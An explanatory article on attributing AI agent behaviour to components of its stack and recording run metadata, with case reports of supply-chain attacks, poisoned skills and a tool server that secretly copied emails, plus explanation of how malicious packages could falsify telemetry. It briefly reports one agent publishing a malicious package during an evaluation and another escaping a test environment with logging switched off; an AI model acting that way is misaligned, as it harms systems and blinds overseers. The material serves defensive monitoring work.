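# Tracing an AI agent's behaviour to the provider, model, SDK and packages it runs on

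## What an AI agent runs on and what can go wrong in each layer

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses an action, ordinary programs carry it out and return the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. Businesses use agents to write code, match invoices and answer customers. The person or organisation that deploys an agent, called its operator, usually writes only a small part of what the agent runs on. The model runs on another company's servers. A third-party library connects the agent to the model and depends on other libraries, often hundreds of them. The agent may also use tools from public collections that anyone can contribute to.

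These parts together make up the agent's stack: all the technical components on which its behaviour depends, from the model down to the machine that hosts the agent. A component is one identifiable part, such as a dated version of a model or a numbered release of a package. Any component can alter what the agent does, because someone has sabotaged it or because its maintainers changed it and told nobody. Attribution here means tracing behaviour to a component. (Security researchers also use the word for identifying an attacker, which is a different job.)

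### One request, from the harness to the model and back

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The request goes first to the harness, the program around the model that runs the agent's loop and supplies prompts, memory, settings and tools. Claude Code, Cursor and Cline are coding harnesses. The harness builds one long text for the model, starting with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the user usually does not see. It then adds descriptions of the available tools, the developer's message and some of the project's files.

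Skills may add to this text. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes a skill as a package built around a file called SKILL.md, with installation scripts, auxiliary code and a list of dependencies. Users install skills much as they install browser extensions. The model receives the SKILL.md text as trusted context, so both the text and the code in a skill can change what the agent does.

The harness passes the finished text to a software development kit (SDK), the library through which an agent calls a model. The SDK turns the text into a web request and adds the operator's access key. Both the harness and the SDK depend on packages, units of reusable code that developers publish in registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). A package can require other packages, which can require still others. A package installed only because another package needs it is called a transitive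 dependency, and the developer may never have heard of it. A program called a package manager chooses which version of each package to install and can record the exact versions in a file called a lockfile.

The request includes a model name. If the name is an alias, its target can change, so the same name can refer to one model in March and its successor in April. A snapshot is a dated name whose target is meant to stay fixed. Some operators send their requests through a gateway, a service that forwards each request to one of several providers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes one widely used gateway, OpenRouter, as an entrance to more than 60 providers and 500 models. The provider is the organisation whose servers run the model. It need not be the model's developer, because once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers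 set by training), any company with enough hardware can offer that model. An endpoint is an address at which one provider serves one named model, so a single name at the gateway can stand for several endpoints.

The request enters the provider's serving stack, which comprises the hardware, compilers, routing and inference software (the software that runs the trained model). The inference software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes it in a batch with other customers' requests. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Chauvin and colleagues explain that identical requests come back with slightly different probabilities even when nothing has changed, because the other requests in the batch and the particular processor affect the arithmetic. A single odd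 answer is therefore weak evidence of a change or fault.

The output returns through the gateway and the SDK to the harness. For a coding agent, it often contains a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments, such as the command that runs the tests. The model doesn't execute the call. The harness parses it and either runs it on the host machine or passes it to a tool server, a separate program that offers tools to agents. Most tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024 and which *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls the de facto standard. The harness adds the tool's result to the text and sends everything to the model again. A run is one task from beginning to end. A long run can include dozens of these round trips, which may not all go through the same components.

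### Accidents and attacks, layer by layer

Ordinary software faults cause a good deal of strange behaviour. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, gathered 13,602 issues and code changes from 40 open-source agent projects and examined a sample of 385 faults by hand. The most common root cause, at 28.0%, was a data schema mismatch, in which one part of the system produced data in a shape that another part did not accept. Dependency drift, in which packages change and the agent's own code no longer works with them, caused 21.9%. Many of the faults were not obvious, because weak error handling and sparse logs hid the cause. The sample comes from popular Python projects and from problems that somebody noticed and closed, so it covers the operator's side of the stack but not the provider's.

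The provider's side is harder to observe. Chauvin and colleagues note that a provider can change the hardware, the inference software, the model itself or its numerical precision without the customer seeing it (a quantised model stores its weights less precisely, which saves money). Over more than four months they watched 189 endpoints and found 37 suspected changes. They could not confirm these because there is no public record to check them against, and their method does not distinguish a new model from new hardware. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two would not share details. Anthropic has published two investigations that traced complaints about its Claude models to the software around the model, not its weights.

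Attackers have concentrated on the layers they can reach through public registries. According to The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026), someone used a compromised publishing token in February 2026 to release a version of the Cline harness with one added line, which installed a second agent, OpenClaw, on the user's machine. The release was available for about eight hours and was downloaded roughly 4,000 times. In October, a malicious release of the SDK for Tensorlake, a platform that runs agents in isolated environments, harvested credentials during installation, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026). The isolation did not prevent the theft because the SDK is installed outside it, on the developer's own machine. Gateway software is exposed in the same way, as the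 compromise of the LiteLLM package showed.

Attackers can hide harmful code more easily in transitive dependencies than in direct ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious npm Dependency Linked to AI Assisted Commit Targets Crypto Wallets* (2026) describes a campaign in which attackers published packages that looked like useful tools for cryptocurrency developers. They kept the harmful code in secondary packages, which they replaced repeatedly while the visible ones kept their good reputation. One package from the campaign entered an autonomous trading agent through a code change that Anthropic's Claude Opus model reportedly co-authored.

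Skills can be dangerous partly because instructions hidden in SKILL.md reach the model as trusted context. An author can poison a skill before publishing it or in a later update. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) divides the skill supply chain into authors, registries, the developers or agents that install skills, and the environments in which skills run; tampering at an early stage carries forward to the later ones. A software bill of materials, the usual list of a program's components, will not always reveal the tampering. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* argues that such lists are incomplete for agents because agents load some components only while running.

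The table sets out the layers, with a typical way in which each could alter behaviour.

| Layer | Who controls it | Can the operator see a change? | Malicious example | Accidental example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider and route | The provider and any gateway; the operator chooses the model name and sometimes the route | Partly: a gateway may report which provider answered, but not what happened there | A provider quietly answers with a cheaper model than the one the operator requested | A gateway switches to a provider with different settings |
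| Model | Its developer, and the provider that hosts the copy | Rarely; a snapshot name is a promise that the operator cannot inspect | An insider plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off | An alias moves to a newer model with other habits |
| Serving stack | The provider | No, except through its effect on outputs | An intruder alters the inference software | New software or hardware shifts the token probabilities |
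| Harness and SDK | Vendors or open-source maintainers; the operator chooses the version | Yes, with a record of versions; automatic updates can hide it | A tampered release rewrites prompts or tool calls in transit | A new release changes a default setting or mishandles the model's output |
| Packages | Many separate maintainers | Yes, with a record of the exact versions installed | A poisoned transitive dependency falsifies the data that a tool returns | Dependency drift breaks a function on which the agent relies |
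| Skills and tool servers | Skill authors; whoever runs the server | For installed files, yes; for a remote server, mostly no | Hidden instructions in SKILL.md redirect the agent | A tool returns results in a new format and the agent misreads them |
| System prompt | The operator, the harness vendor and sometimes the provider | The operator's own text, yes; other parties' text only if they disclose it | Someone inserts an unauthorised instruction | An update brings back obsolete instructions |

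### The altered Grok prompts of 2025

The system prompt is easy to overlook because it is neither a model nor a package. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, went wrong in public three times in 2025 because of its system prompt. In February, it began to disregard sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users could inspect the prompt and found an instruction to do this. Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without asking anyone, believing it would help. The company reverted it.

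In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about something else. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reprints the company's statement that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone modified the prompt of the Grok bot on X without authorisation, circumventing code review. Chauvin and colleagues write that xAI blamed both of these incidents on rogue employees. But in its May statement xAI accused nobody, though it promised measures to stop employees from editing the prompt without review. The words "rogue employee" came from Grok's reply to a user, which is not evidence of what caused the malfunction.

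According to xAI, an update to code upstream of the Grok bot accidentally reactivated a set of deprecated instructions on the evening of 7 July. For 16 hours Grok produced antisemitic posts, in one of which it called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that it found the responsible lines by ablation, that is, by removing parts and watching for a difference. One of those lines told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy* quotes xAI as saying that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". Musk had advertised a significant improvement to Grok a few days before the incident, so anyone going by dates alone could easily have blamed a new model.

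Outsiders can check only some of this. In February they read the offending text themselves. After May, xAI published its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, which should have made the next case easier to check. But in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison noted that the July line about political correctness is missing from the published history, and he blamed xAI's manual process for updating it. For July, then, the public has a plausible explanation from xAI, but only xAI could test it.

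### Why systems that share a component fail together

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) define the substrate of an AI system as the technical components that its behaviour depends on and "whose failures it inherits". These are the foundation model, by family and version; the data used to fine-tune and align it; the system's tools and connectors; its guardrails and classifiers; and its hosting environment. Two systems share substrate to the extent that they have these components in common. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that substrate is "not established terminology in this sense" and point to older labels for the same phenomenon, such as algorithmic monoculture and the AI supply chain. They are concerned with auditing, particularly whether an AI auditor will miss the same faults as the agent it examines. Their list has no separate entries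 for packages, the SDK or the system prompt, but anyone tracing an agent's behaviour has to include these too. In that wider sense, substrate and stack mean the same thing.

Agents usually share only some of their layers. Two agents from different vendors may use the same connector framework but different models. A cloud service and a small device may run versions of one model on different hosts. A fault in the shared part affects both agents. Suppose two agents each malfunction on one day in a hundred, for unrelated reasons. By chance, both will malfunction on the same day about once in 10,000 days. Now suppose half of each agent's malfunctions come from a package that both run and that fails for both at once. They will malfunction together about once in 200 days, fifty times as often, although neither has become less reliable. Reliability engineers call the shared fraction of malfunctions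 (here one half) the beta factor, and Ghanem and Al-Bander use their model.

This makes it possible to trace a faulty component, because failures should be more common among the agents that run it. But programs can also fail together without sharing a faulty component. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to one specification, failed together far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are hard for every program, so two agents that go wrong on the same afternoon may share a bad package or may have been given the same difficult task.

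### Which component, which culprit, which other agents

Incident reports tend to mix three questions: which component is responsible; who, if anyone, tampered with it; and which other agents run it. Only the first and third are in scope here.

In a recent attack, the compromised component was soon identified, but the attacker and the affected agents were not. On 17 November 2026, two malicious releases of agent-framework, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for building agents, appeared on PyPI as versions 1.26.1 and 1.26.2. ENTER.CO's *agent-framework, el paquete de Microsoft en PyPI que robó credenciales* reports that nobody had tied the attack to a known campaign, and Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that none of the published analyses explained how the attacker obtained publishing rights. PyPI quarantined the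 first release after 31 minutes and removed the second after about eight. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026) estimated around 150 downloads from the package's usual traffic of 287 an hour, though the same rate over both periods gives nearer 190. Operators can't tell from either estimate whether their own agents were affected.

That depends on what each machine installed, and when. After attackers compromised Axios, another npm package, Microsoft (2026) told customers that their build machines may have been exposed if they had resolved the bad versions during installation or update. Resolving a version means selecting it for installation, which automated builds do without human approval.

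Investigators sometimes identify the attacker. The security firm ReversingLabs attributed the cryptocurrency campaign to Famous Chollima, a group that works for the North Korean state. An operator with the package installed has to remove it regardless of who wrote it. But tracing the attacker and tracing the package can help each other, since the researchers linked more than 60 packages to that one campaign, and the operator can check for the others. The tamperer can also be an AI agent. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* (2026) describes a Claude Mythos 5 agent that published a malicious package on PyPI during an evaluation. The package ran on 15 real systems within about an hour.

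### Harm that behaviour does not show

The Grok incidents were visible in the replies, but the damage from the agent-framework releases was not. Those releases installed a file that Python runs whenever it starts, even if no program uses the framework. The file collected access keys and tokens, searched the environments of up to 300 other processes and sent what it found to an outside address. Both releases still depended on the framework's genuine core, so, as Help Net Security notes, agents built on it kept working as usual. A monitor that checked only their answers and tool calls would have had nothing to flag.

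The Cline release added a program and the Tensorlake release stole credentials, but neither is known to have changed how an agent did its work. A compromised component can therefore alter an agent's behaviour or steal without altering it, and an operator needs different evidence for each case. An agent's behaviour can reveal a rewritten prompt even when every package is clean. To detect theft that leaves behaviour unchanged, the operator has to know what was installed. If the machine still exists, the command `pip show agent-framework` prints the installed version of that package. Many build machines exist for only a few minutes, and once they are gone the operator has to rely on a record made at the time.

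## Recording what each agent runs on

A run record describes the components that a single agent run depended on. Software writes it during the run.

Some entries in an agent's record are observed, which means the operator's own software measured them, for example by hashing a file. A hash function reduces a file of any length to a short digest, and any change to the file gives a different digest. Other entries are declared, which means the software copied down what somebody else stated. The model name in a provider's response is declared, even if it looks precise. Declared entries are still useful, because if the model name changes on the day a problem begins, the operator has a possible cause to investigate.

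### The fields and where to read them

| Field | Where to read it | Observed or declared |
|---|---|---|
| Provider and route | The address the agent connects to; any provider name in a gateway's response | Address observed; the provider behind a gateway declared |
| Model requested | The outgoing request | Observed |
| Model returned | The response | Declared by the provider |
| Backend identifier | The response, if the provider sends one | Declared by the provider |
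| SDK and harness versions | The metadata of the installed packages | Version number declared; a hash of the installed files observed |
| Lockfile hash and package list | The lockfile on disk | Hash observed; the list declares what the package manager should install |
| Container image digest | The container runtime, from outside the container | Observed |
| Skill versions | The skill's folder and the repository it came from | Hash of the folder observed; name and version declared |
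| Tool-server versions | Installed files for a local server; the server's opening message for a remote one | Local files observed; remote version declared |
| Digests of the system prompt and tool descriptions | The outgoing request | Observed, except for text that the provider adds |
| Sampling and reasoning settings | The outgoing request | Observed as a request; the provider may not follow it |
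| Time and region | The operator's clock; the provider's address or account settings | Time observed; region declared |

A container image is the packaged set of files used to start a container, an isolated environment for running software. An image's name can later point to different contents, so the record needs to include the digest, which identifies the exact contents.

A package's version number can be misleading because it comes from a text file that the package itself installs, and a tampered copy can carry any number. Ghanem and Al-Bander require an auditor to record the configuration in force at run time for a similar reason. They cite a security package that silently loaded a reduced set of rules and so was not the component that its name and version suggested. Recording a hash of the installed files along with the loaded settings lets an auditor detect both altered code and cases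 like this one.

Many harnesses insert the date or the name of the working folder into the system prompt, so a digest of the full text can change even when nobody has edited the instructions. Operators can hash the template before the harness fills it in, and hash the full text separately. They should compute the digest of the tool descriptions from the exact text the harness sends, in the same order, because the order can affect which tool the model chooses.

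If a request omits a sampling setting, the provider's default applies, and the provider can change that default. The record should therefore distinguish an unset temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is) from a temperature of 1. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* lists seven levels of reasoning effort, from "none" to "max". It also notes that the service tier that handled a request may differ from the tier the customer requested, so the record should include both. Because a long run can reach several backends, the provider, returned model and backend identifier should be recorded for each model call.

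### Computing a stack fingerprint

The record below describes one run of an imaginary invoice agent with three packages. All the values are invented, and the digests have 12 characters instead of the usual 64. Each field has one entry because every model call in this run returned the same values.

```json
{
  "run_id": "run-2041",
  "started": "2026-11-18T09:12:44Z",
  "stack": {
    "provider": "provider-b",
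    "route": "gateway.example",
    "region": "eu-west",
    "model_requested": "model-x",
    "model_returned": "model-x-2026-10-01",
    "backend_id": null,
    "sdk": "example-sdk 1.8.4",
    "harness": "invoice-agent 3.2.0",
    "lockfile": "7b1e90c4a2d5",
    "image": "e40c12f7739a",
    "skills": ["pdf-tables 0.4.1 c93b5520de18"],
    "tool_servers": ["mail-server 1.0.15 51fa08be6c37"],
    "system_prompt": "0d8827ab41f6",
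    "tool_descriptions": "b6e3719c504d",
    "settings": {
      "temperature": null,
      "reasoning_effort": "high",
      "tier_requested": "auto",
      "tier_returned": "default"
    }
  },
  "packages": ["example-sdk 1.8.4", "http-client 2.3.0", "json-tools 5.1.2"],
  "scope": {
    "written_by": "collector outside the container",
    "completed": true,
    "population": "all 14 model calls in the run",
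    "excluded": ["software on the provider's servers: not visible"]
  }
}
```

The stack fingerprint is a digest of the part labelled `stack`. It excludes the run's name and start time because they would give every run a different fingerprint. It also excludes the package list because the lockfile hash already covers it.

To compute the fingerprint, a program first puts the fields into a fixed order, here alphabetical, since the same values in another order would give another digest. It then serialises them, which means writing them out as one line of text, and hashes the line with SHA-256, a standard hash function. With the record saved as `run.json`, this takes four lines of Python:

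```python
import hashlib, json
stack = json.load(open("run.json"))["stack"]
text = json.dumps(stack, sort_keys=True, separators=(",", ":"))
print(hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest())
```

The serialised text begins `{"backend_id":null,"harness":"invoice-agent 3.2.0",` and the last line prints the fingerprint, a string of 64 hexadecimal characters. Small differences in format change the fingerprint. For example, the numbers 1 and 1.0 serialise differently. Python's `sort_keys` option orders the named fields but not the items in a list, so the collector has to sort the list of skills itself.

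Two runs with equal fingerprints had the same recorded stack. When a new fingerprint appears, the operator knows that something changed but can't tell what from the digest. For example, the SHA-256 digest of `hello` begins 2cf24dba and that of `Hello` begins 185f8db3, although the words differ by only one capital letter. The fields therefore have to be kept beside the digest, so that the operator can compare them to find the change and search the package lists to find every run that used a bad package.

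Grouping runs by fingerprint alone also makes the groups too small. An operator with 3 providers, 4 models, 6 SDK versions and 10 lockfiles has 3 × 4 × 6 × 10 = 720 possible combinations. If 10,000 runs are spread evenly, each combination has about 14. If one run in a hundred is abnormal, most combinations will contain no abnormal runs. Grouping the same runs by one component at a time gives about 3,333 for each provider, 1,667 for each SDK version and 1,000 for each lockfile, which is enough to start comparing rates of abnormal behaviour.

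### What current telemetry contains

Much agent software can already export part of such a record. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for telemetry, the data that software sends out about its activity. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one step, such as a model call, with named attributes. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists about 50 attributes for generative AI, including the requested model, the returned model, the provider, the temperature and the agent's version. In OpenTelemetry's examples, an agent requests `gpt-4` and the returned model is `gpt-4-0613`, so recording both attributes shows which snapshot the alias pointed to.

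The provider attribute can name the wrong company. Many companies offer their models through an interface that imitates OpenAI's, so an agent can use OpenAI's SDK to reach a model on another company's servers. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for OpenAI client operations* require the value "openai" for calls through that SDK. According to OpenTelemetry's attribute registry, the value reflects the software's "best knowledge" and may differ from the actual provider. The server address, which OpenTelemetry recommends but does not require, is a useful check. Software that follows the conventions records the system prompt text and tool definitions only if the operator asks for them.

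OpenAI's `system_fingerprint` was the best-known attempt at a backend identifier. It was a short code that stood for the configuration behind the model, and customers could watch it for changes. By November 2026 OpenAI had marked the field and the accompanying `seed` setting as deprecated, and the sample response in its reference no longer includes the field. OpenTelemetry still recommends recording it, and in March 2026 Microsoft was still telling Azure OpenAI customers to monitor it. An operator who built an alarm on this field should check that the alarm still receives a value, because a missing code looks much like an unchanged one.

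Operators who run open models on their own servers can have a better identifier. vLLM's *fingerprint* describes how vLLM, a widely used open-source inference program, builds the same field from its version number, the way it splits the model across processors and the first eight characters of a hash of its configuration. The hash covers the model's identity and numerical precision, among other settings. But whoever runs the server can replace the identifier with any text they like or switch it off, so when another company runs vLLM, its customers have to trust that company to report the identifier accurately.

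Anthropic documents the telemetry export from its Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on the program behind Claude Code. The export is off until the operator turns it on. Its spans record the model name, tool name and duration, but not the content of prompts or files. Separate events record connections to tool servers, and the monitoring company SquaredUp describes another event that is sent when a skill becomes active. In 2025, Anthropic's standard attributes left out the Claude Code version by default, which made it harder to connect a change in behaviour with an update.

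For *What OpenTelemetry Can and Cannot Tell You About Your AI Agents* (2026), Kovrr, a company that sells AI governance software, tested what five coding agents export. It gave Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot CLI and Claude Cowork the same task over six recorded sessions. The share of span attributes with standard OpenTelemetry names ranged from 5% to 100%. A search for the standard names would therefore miss most of what some agents send, without reporting an error.

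The published specifications support Kovrr's main points, though Kovrr has a product to sell. Kovrr found that every generative-AI attribute still had the status "development", meaning its name may change. OpenTelemetry's page on OpenAI calls gives all its generative-AI attributes that status and lists only the general-purpose attributes for errors, server address and port as stable. Anthropic warns that its span names, which begin with `claude_code`, may change between releases. OpenTelemetry has also moved the generative-AI attributes into their own repository, where Kovrr counted 63 attributes and found no tagged release in August.

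OpenTelemetry's list of generative-AI attributes lacks several fields of the run record: the lockfile hash, the package list, the SDK version, the container image digest, the version of each skill and tool server, and the reasoning effort. OpenTelemetry has separate general-purpose attributes for container images and cloud regions, but someone has to fill them in. Operators can easily record the remaining fields, because Anthropic and most other vendors let them attach their own attributes. An operator can compute the stack fingerprint and the lockfile hash when the agent starts and attach them to every span the agent emits.

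### Why skills need their own fields

A project's lockfile usually doesn't record skills. Developers tend to copy a skill's folder into a project, and the copy doesn't keep a record of the repository, path and version it came from. In *Skills Are Not Islands*, Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) worked out what public skills depend on, partly because of this problem.

Skills have no standard way to declare dependencies, so Jia and colleagues wrote a program that looks for evidence of them. It reads the structured header of each SKILL.md file, then searches the instructions and scripts. It counts an installation command as a dependency, but counts a package that is merely mentioned only if the name exactly matches one in a registry and the context suggests that the skill needs it. It then repeats this for each skill and package it finds until it has followed the whole chain. On a hand-labelled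 set of skills, the program's F1 score, which penalises both missed and false dependencies, was 0.95 out of 1.

In an analysis of 1.43 million skills, 58.73% shared a name with at least one other skill, so to identify a skill, the record needs a hash of its folder as well as its name. The most common dependencies were external services (22.25% of skills), packages (15.48%) and other skills (8.92%).

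Reused skills bring in packages that the developer never sees. Jia and colleagues found that 71.87% of the npm packages and 73.33% of the PyPI packages in their dependency graphs came in through another skill and weren't mentioned in the top-level skill. They recommend that developers keep something like a lockfile for skills, listing exact versions and source repositories. Their program infers dependencies from text and may list some that a given agent never installs, so an operator still has to record what each agent loaded.

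In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied accidental flaws in all 48,682 skills that were on ClawHub, the largest public skill registry, in March 2026. Only 3,188 had a dependency file that their scanner could use. Of the skills with resolvable dependencies, 49.6% relied on a package version with a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities). In 78.3% of those skills, the flaw was already public when the author published the skill. By contrast, most npm packages become vulnerable only after release.

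Even these figures depend on records that few authors keep. When a skill's Python file names a package without an exact version, the scanner picks a version on the day of the scan. An agent that installed the skill on another day may have a different version.

Li and colleagues then tested whether an attacker could exploit the flaws by planting instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. The agent's input could reach the vulnerable function in only 3.0% of the skills with a vulnerable dependency. Flaws in the skills' own code were much easier to exploit. The researchers tested 22 of them in a sandbox and exploited 21. An old package in a run record is therefore weak evidence that the package caused an anomaly. This doesn't apply to malicious packages, which the study left out, because their code can run during installation or when a program loads them, whatever the agent's input.

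The researchers also ran 200 flagged skills with a live agent. The attacker's command ran in 48.5% of them, but it reached a flaw in the skill itself in only 5.0%. In almost all the other cases, the agent's own shell (the program that executes typed commands) ran the attacker's command before the skill had started. An operator reading the log would see a call to the skill followed by a strange command and might well blame the skill, although the fault lay in how the harness built and ran the command. No one can notice this unless the record includes the harness version.

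### Tool servers that change after approval

A user typically approves a tool server once, when connecting it to the agent, but the server's code can change after that. In September 2025 this happened with postmark-mcp, an npm package that let agents send email through the Postmark service. Koi, the security company that found the problem, reported that 15 versions had worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the package's developer controlled. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and had never published its own tool server on npm.

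The agents did not notice the copying, because each email was sent and the tool reported success. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the malicious version to 17 September. OSV, an open vulnerability database, published its entry, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), on 26 September. Koi put the downloads at 1,500 a week and ThaiCERT at 1,643 in total, but neither figure measures how many agents sent mail through the package. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but installed copies continued to send and copy emails.

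Several fields of a run record would not have shown this change. The name stayed the same, and a digest of the tool descriptions would have too, because by Koi's account the added line was the only difference. The version number changed from 1.0.15 to 1.0.16, and the hash of the installed files also changed. An operator who had recorded those fields could have listed every run that used the bad version, even after npm no longer had the files to compare.

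Tool descriptions were not meant to show what an agent runs on. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* points out that tool servers declare the form of their inputs and outputs but not what they can do. It also describes MCPShield, a tool that stores SHA-512 digests of server configurations in `mcp.lock.json` to detect tampering. The digests reveal edits to a configuration, but if the configuration names a package without a version, a new release can be installed without changing the configuration or its digest.

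For a remote server, the operator can record only the version the server declares and the tool descriptions it sends. Whoever runs the server could add a malicious line like the one in postmark-mcp without changing the version or the descriptions. Legitimate servers also change their descriptions often. Postmark's own tool server grew from 4 tools to 24 in about a year. A new digest is a reason to look at what changed, though the change will usually be harmless.

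Few organisations know which tool servers they use. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes how the software company began recording the actions of the Cursor coding agent on its developers' machines. Until then, its list of tool servers had included only those that people remembered to mention. The records revealed more than 300 tool servers, 86% of which had only one or two users.

### Who could have falsified the record

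A malicious package in the agent's process can write false telemetry about itself. In Python and JavaScript, packages in the same process share memory, and any of them can replace the others' functions. A malicious package could make the version check return the number of a clean release, or delete records of its network connections from the log before the log leaves the process.

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence by asking who could have altered it without anyone finding out. Their scale, applied to run records, looks like this:

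| Grade | Kind of evidence | Who could still falsify it undetected | Example in a run record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | The agent, the operator, the host and the provider | Telemetry that the agent's process writes about itself |
| 1 | Logs outside the agent's control | The operator or host, and the provider | A provider's usage log |
| 2 | Signed logs, with digests lodged with an outside witness | A provider that invents an entry before signing it | Records whose digests a third party holds |
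| 3 | Records from attested execution, in which protected hardware certifies the code that is running | Someone who has broken the hardware's protection | A run inside a certified environment |

Higher grades take more work to set up. The signatures and witnesses used at grade 2 reveal only changes made after the record was signed. If a malicious package supplies a false version number before then, the system will preserve the false number. Attested execution can establish which code ran, but not that the code was harmless. Ghanem and Al-Bander give a body of evidence the grade of its weakest essential record, so a conclusion that depends on one self-reported version number is grade 0, even if its other records have higher grades.

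The practical remedy is to record as much as possible from outside the agent's process, so that the records don't depend on the agent's own account. The container runtime can report the image digest, and a separate program on the host can hash the installed packages and skills. A proxy server that all the agent's traffic must pass through can log the address, the model requested and the model returned. Any disagreement between these records and the agent's account is worth investigating. However, the proxy must be able to decrypt the traffic to read the model's name, which makes it a valuable target for attackers.

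Existing telemetry exports are only partly separate from the agent. With the Claude Agent SDK, a child process writes the telemetry but takes its settings from the parent application's environment, so malicious code in the application could redirect the telemetry or turn it off. Kovrr found that all five agents in its test read their telemetry settings from a file or variable under the developer's control. Claude Code and GitHub Copilot now let administrators impose the settings centrally, though Kovrr did not test this. No agent tried to hide during Kovrr's sessions, but Kovrr describes an OpenAI agent that took steps to do so in July 2026, when it broke out of a test environment and joined Hugging Face's internal network with an option that switched logging off.

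Elastic used hooks, which are points where Cursor runs an outside program and passes it a description of what the agent is doing. A script of about 280 lines saves each description, and a separate program sends it to a central database. In roughly two months this produced over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines. The script runs outside the agent but on the same computer, where a developer with administrator rights can edit or remove it. Elastic therefore looks for machines that are active but have stopped sending events, which makes tampering noticeable but doesn't prevent it.

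Even an accurate record can mislead if its readers don't know what it leaves out. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore require each important record to include whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from, and what it excluded and why. They cite a survey of 3,413 public web addresses that discarded 82 readings as possibly partial. In 74 of these, the download had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the instrument's limit. A digest of such a file is correct, but it covers only the beginning of the page.

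Agent telemetry can go missing in similar ways. According to Anthropic, its export sends traces and logs every five seconds by default, and a process killed between sends loses any data still waiting. If the receiving server is unreachable, the agent keeps running and the data is lost without a warning. At Elastic, the rollout looked successful everywhere, but no events arrived because Cursor reads its hook settings only at startup and nobody had restarted it. A package may therefore have been used in a run even if an incomplete record doesn't list it, which is why the example record includes a `scope` block.

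### Storage, privacy and leaks

The example run record takes up a little over a kilobyte, so 10,000 of them need about 10 to 15 megabytes. A list of several hundred packages is larger, but the operator can store it once for each lockfile hash. Full telemetry is much larger. In Kovrr's test, Codex produced 2.7 megabytes for a four-step task, and 10,000 such runs would fill 27 gigabytes. Sampling reduces the volume but can discard a run that the operator later needs to trace. Operators can instead keep a run record for every run and full traces for only some.

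Prompts, file contents and command output are the main privacy risk, and tracing a component seldom requires keeping them for every run. Elastic's script is meant to record commands, file paths and tool names but no prompts, file contents or model responses. The commands can still contain passwords. Elastic restricted access to the data to a small team and told its developers what it would collect before it began. Vendors' assurances also need checking. Kovrr read that GitHub Copilot CLI would refuse to export data over an unencrypted connection, but then observed it sending 407 kilobytes, including prompts, over one.

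A digest doesn't hide text that an outsider can guess or obtain. Anyone who can guess a short system prompt or download a public project's lockfile can hash that text and compare the result with the recorded digest. A keyed hash, which mixes a secret into the calculation, prevents this as long as the secret stays safe.

An attacker with a leaked inventory would learn which old packages an operator runs, which tool servers can read its email and which obscure dependency all its agents share. The list of known flaws is probably the least useful part to an attacker, since Li and colleagues could reach so few of them. The shared dependency is more useful, because an attacker who compromises it reaches every agent at once. But without an inventory, the operator can't tell which agents to stop after such a compromise. It makes sense to keep the inventory but split it, so that analysts who look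 for patterns work with keyed fingerprints and a few fields, while the full package lists stay in a store that few people can open.

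## What a lockfile hash proves and what it does not

Equal lockfile hashes show that two lockfiles were identical, but not that two agents ran the same code, which is what an investigator usually wants to know. The package manager still has to download and install the listed packages, the agent then loads some of them, and the result can vary between machines.

### From a version range to running code

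Suppose the invoice agent in the example record needs a package called `http-client`. The agent's developer lists the package in a specification file, which npm calls `package.json`, usually with a range of acceptable versions. In npm's notation, `^2.3.0` accepts any version from 2.3.0 up to but not including 3.0.0, while `~2.3.0` accepts only those below 2.4.0. A bare `2.3.0` accepts only that version. Specifying an exact version is called pinning. When a developer adds a package, npm writes the `^` form, the widest of the three, by default. The code then reaches the agent in six steps.

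1. The package manager resolves the ranges. It asks the registry which versions exist, picks one for each package the developer named, and does the same for every package that those need. The outcome depends on the day, because a new release can fall inside an old range.
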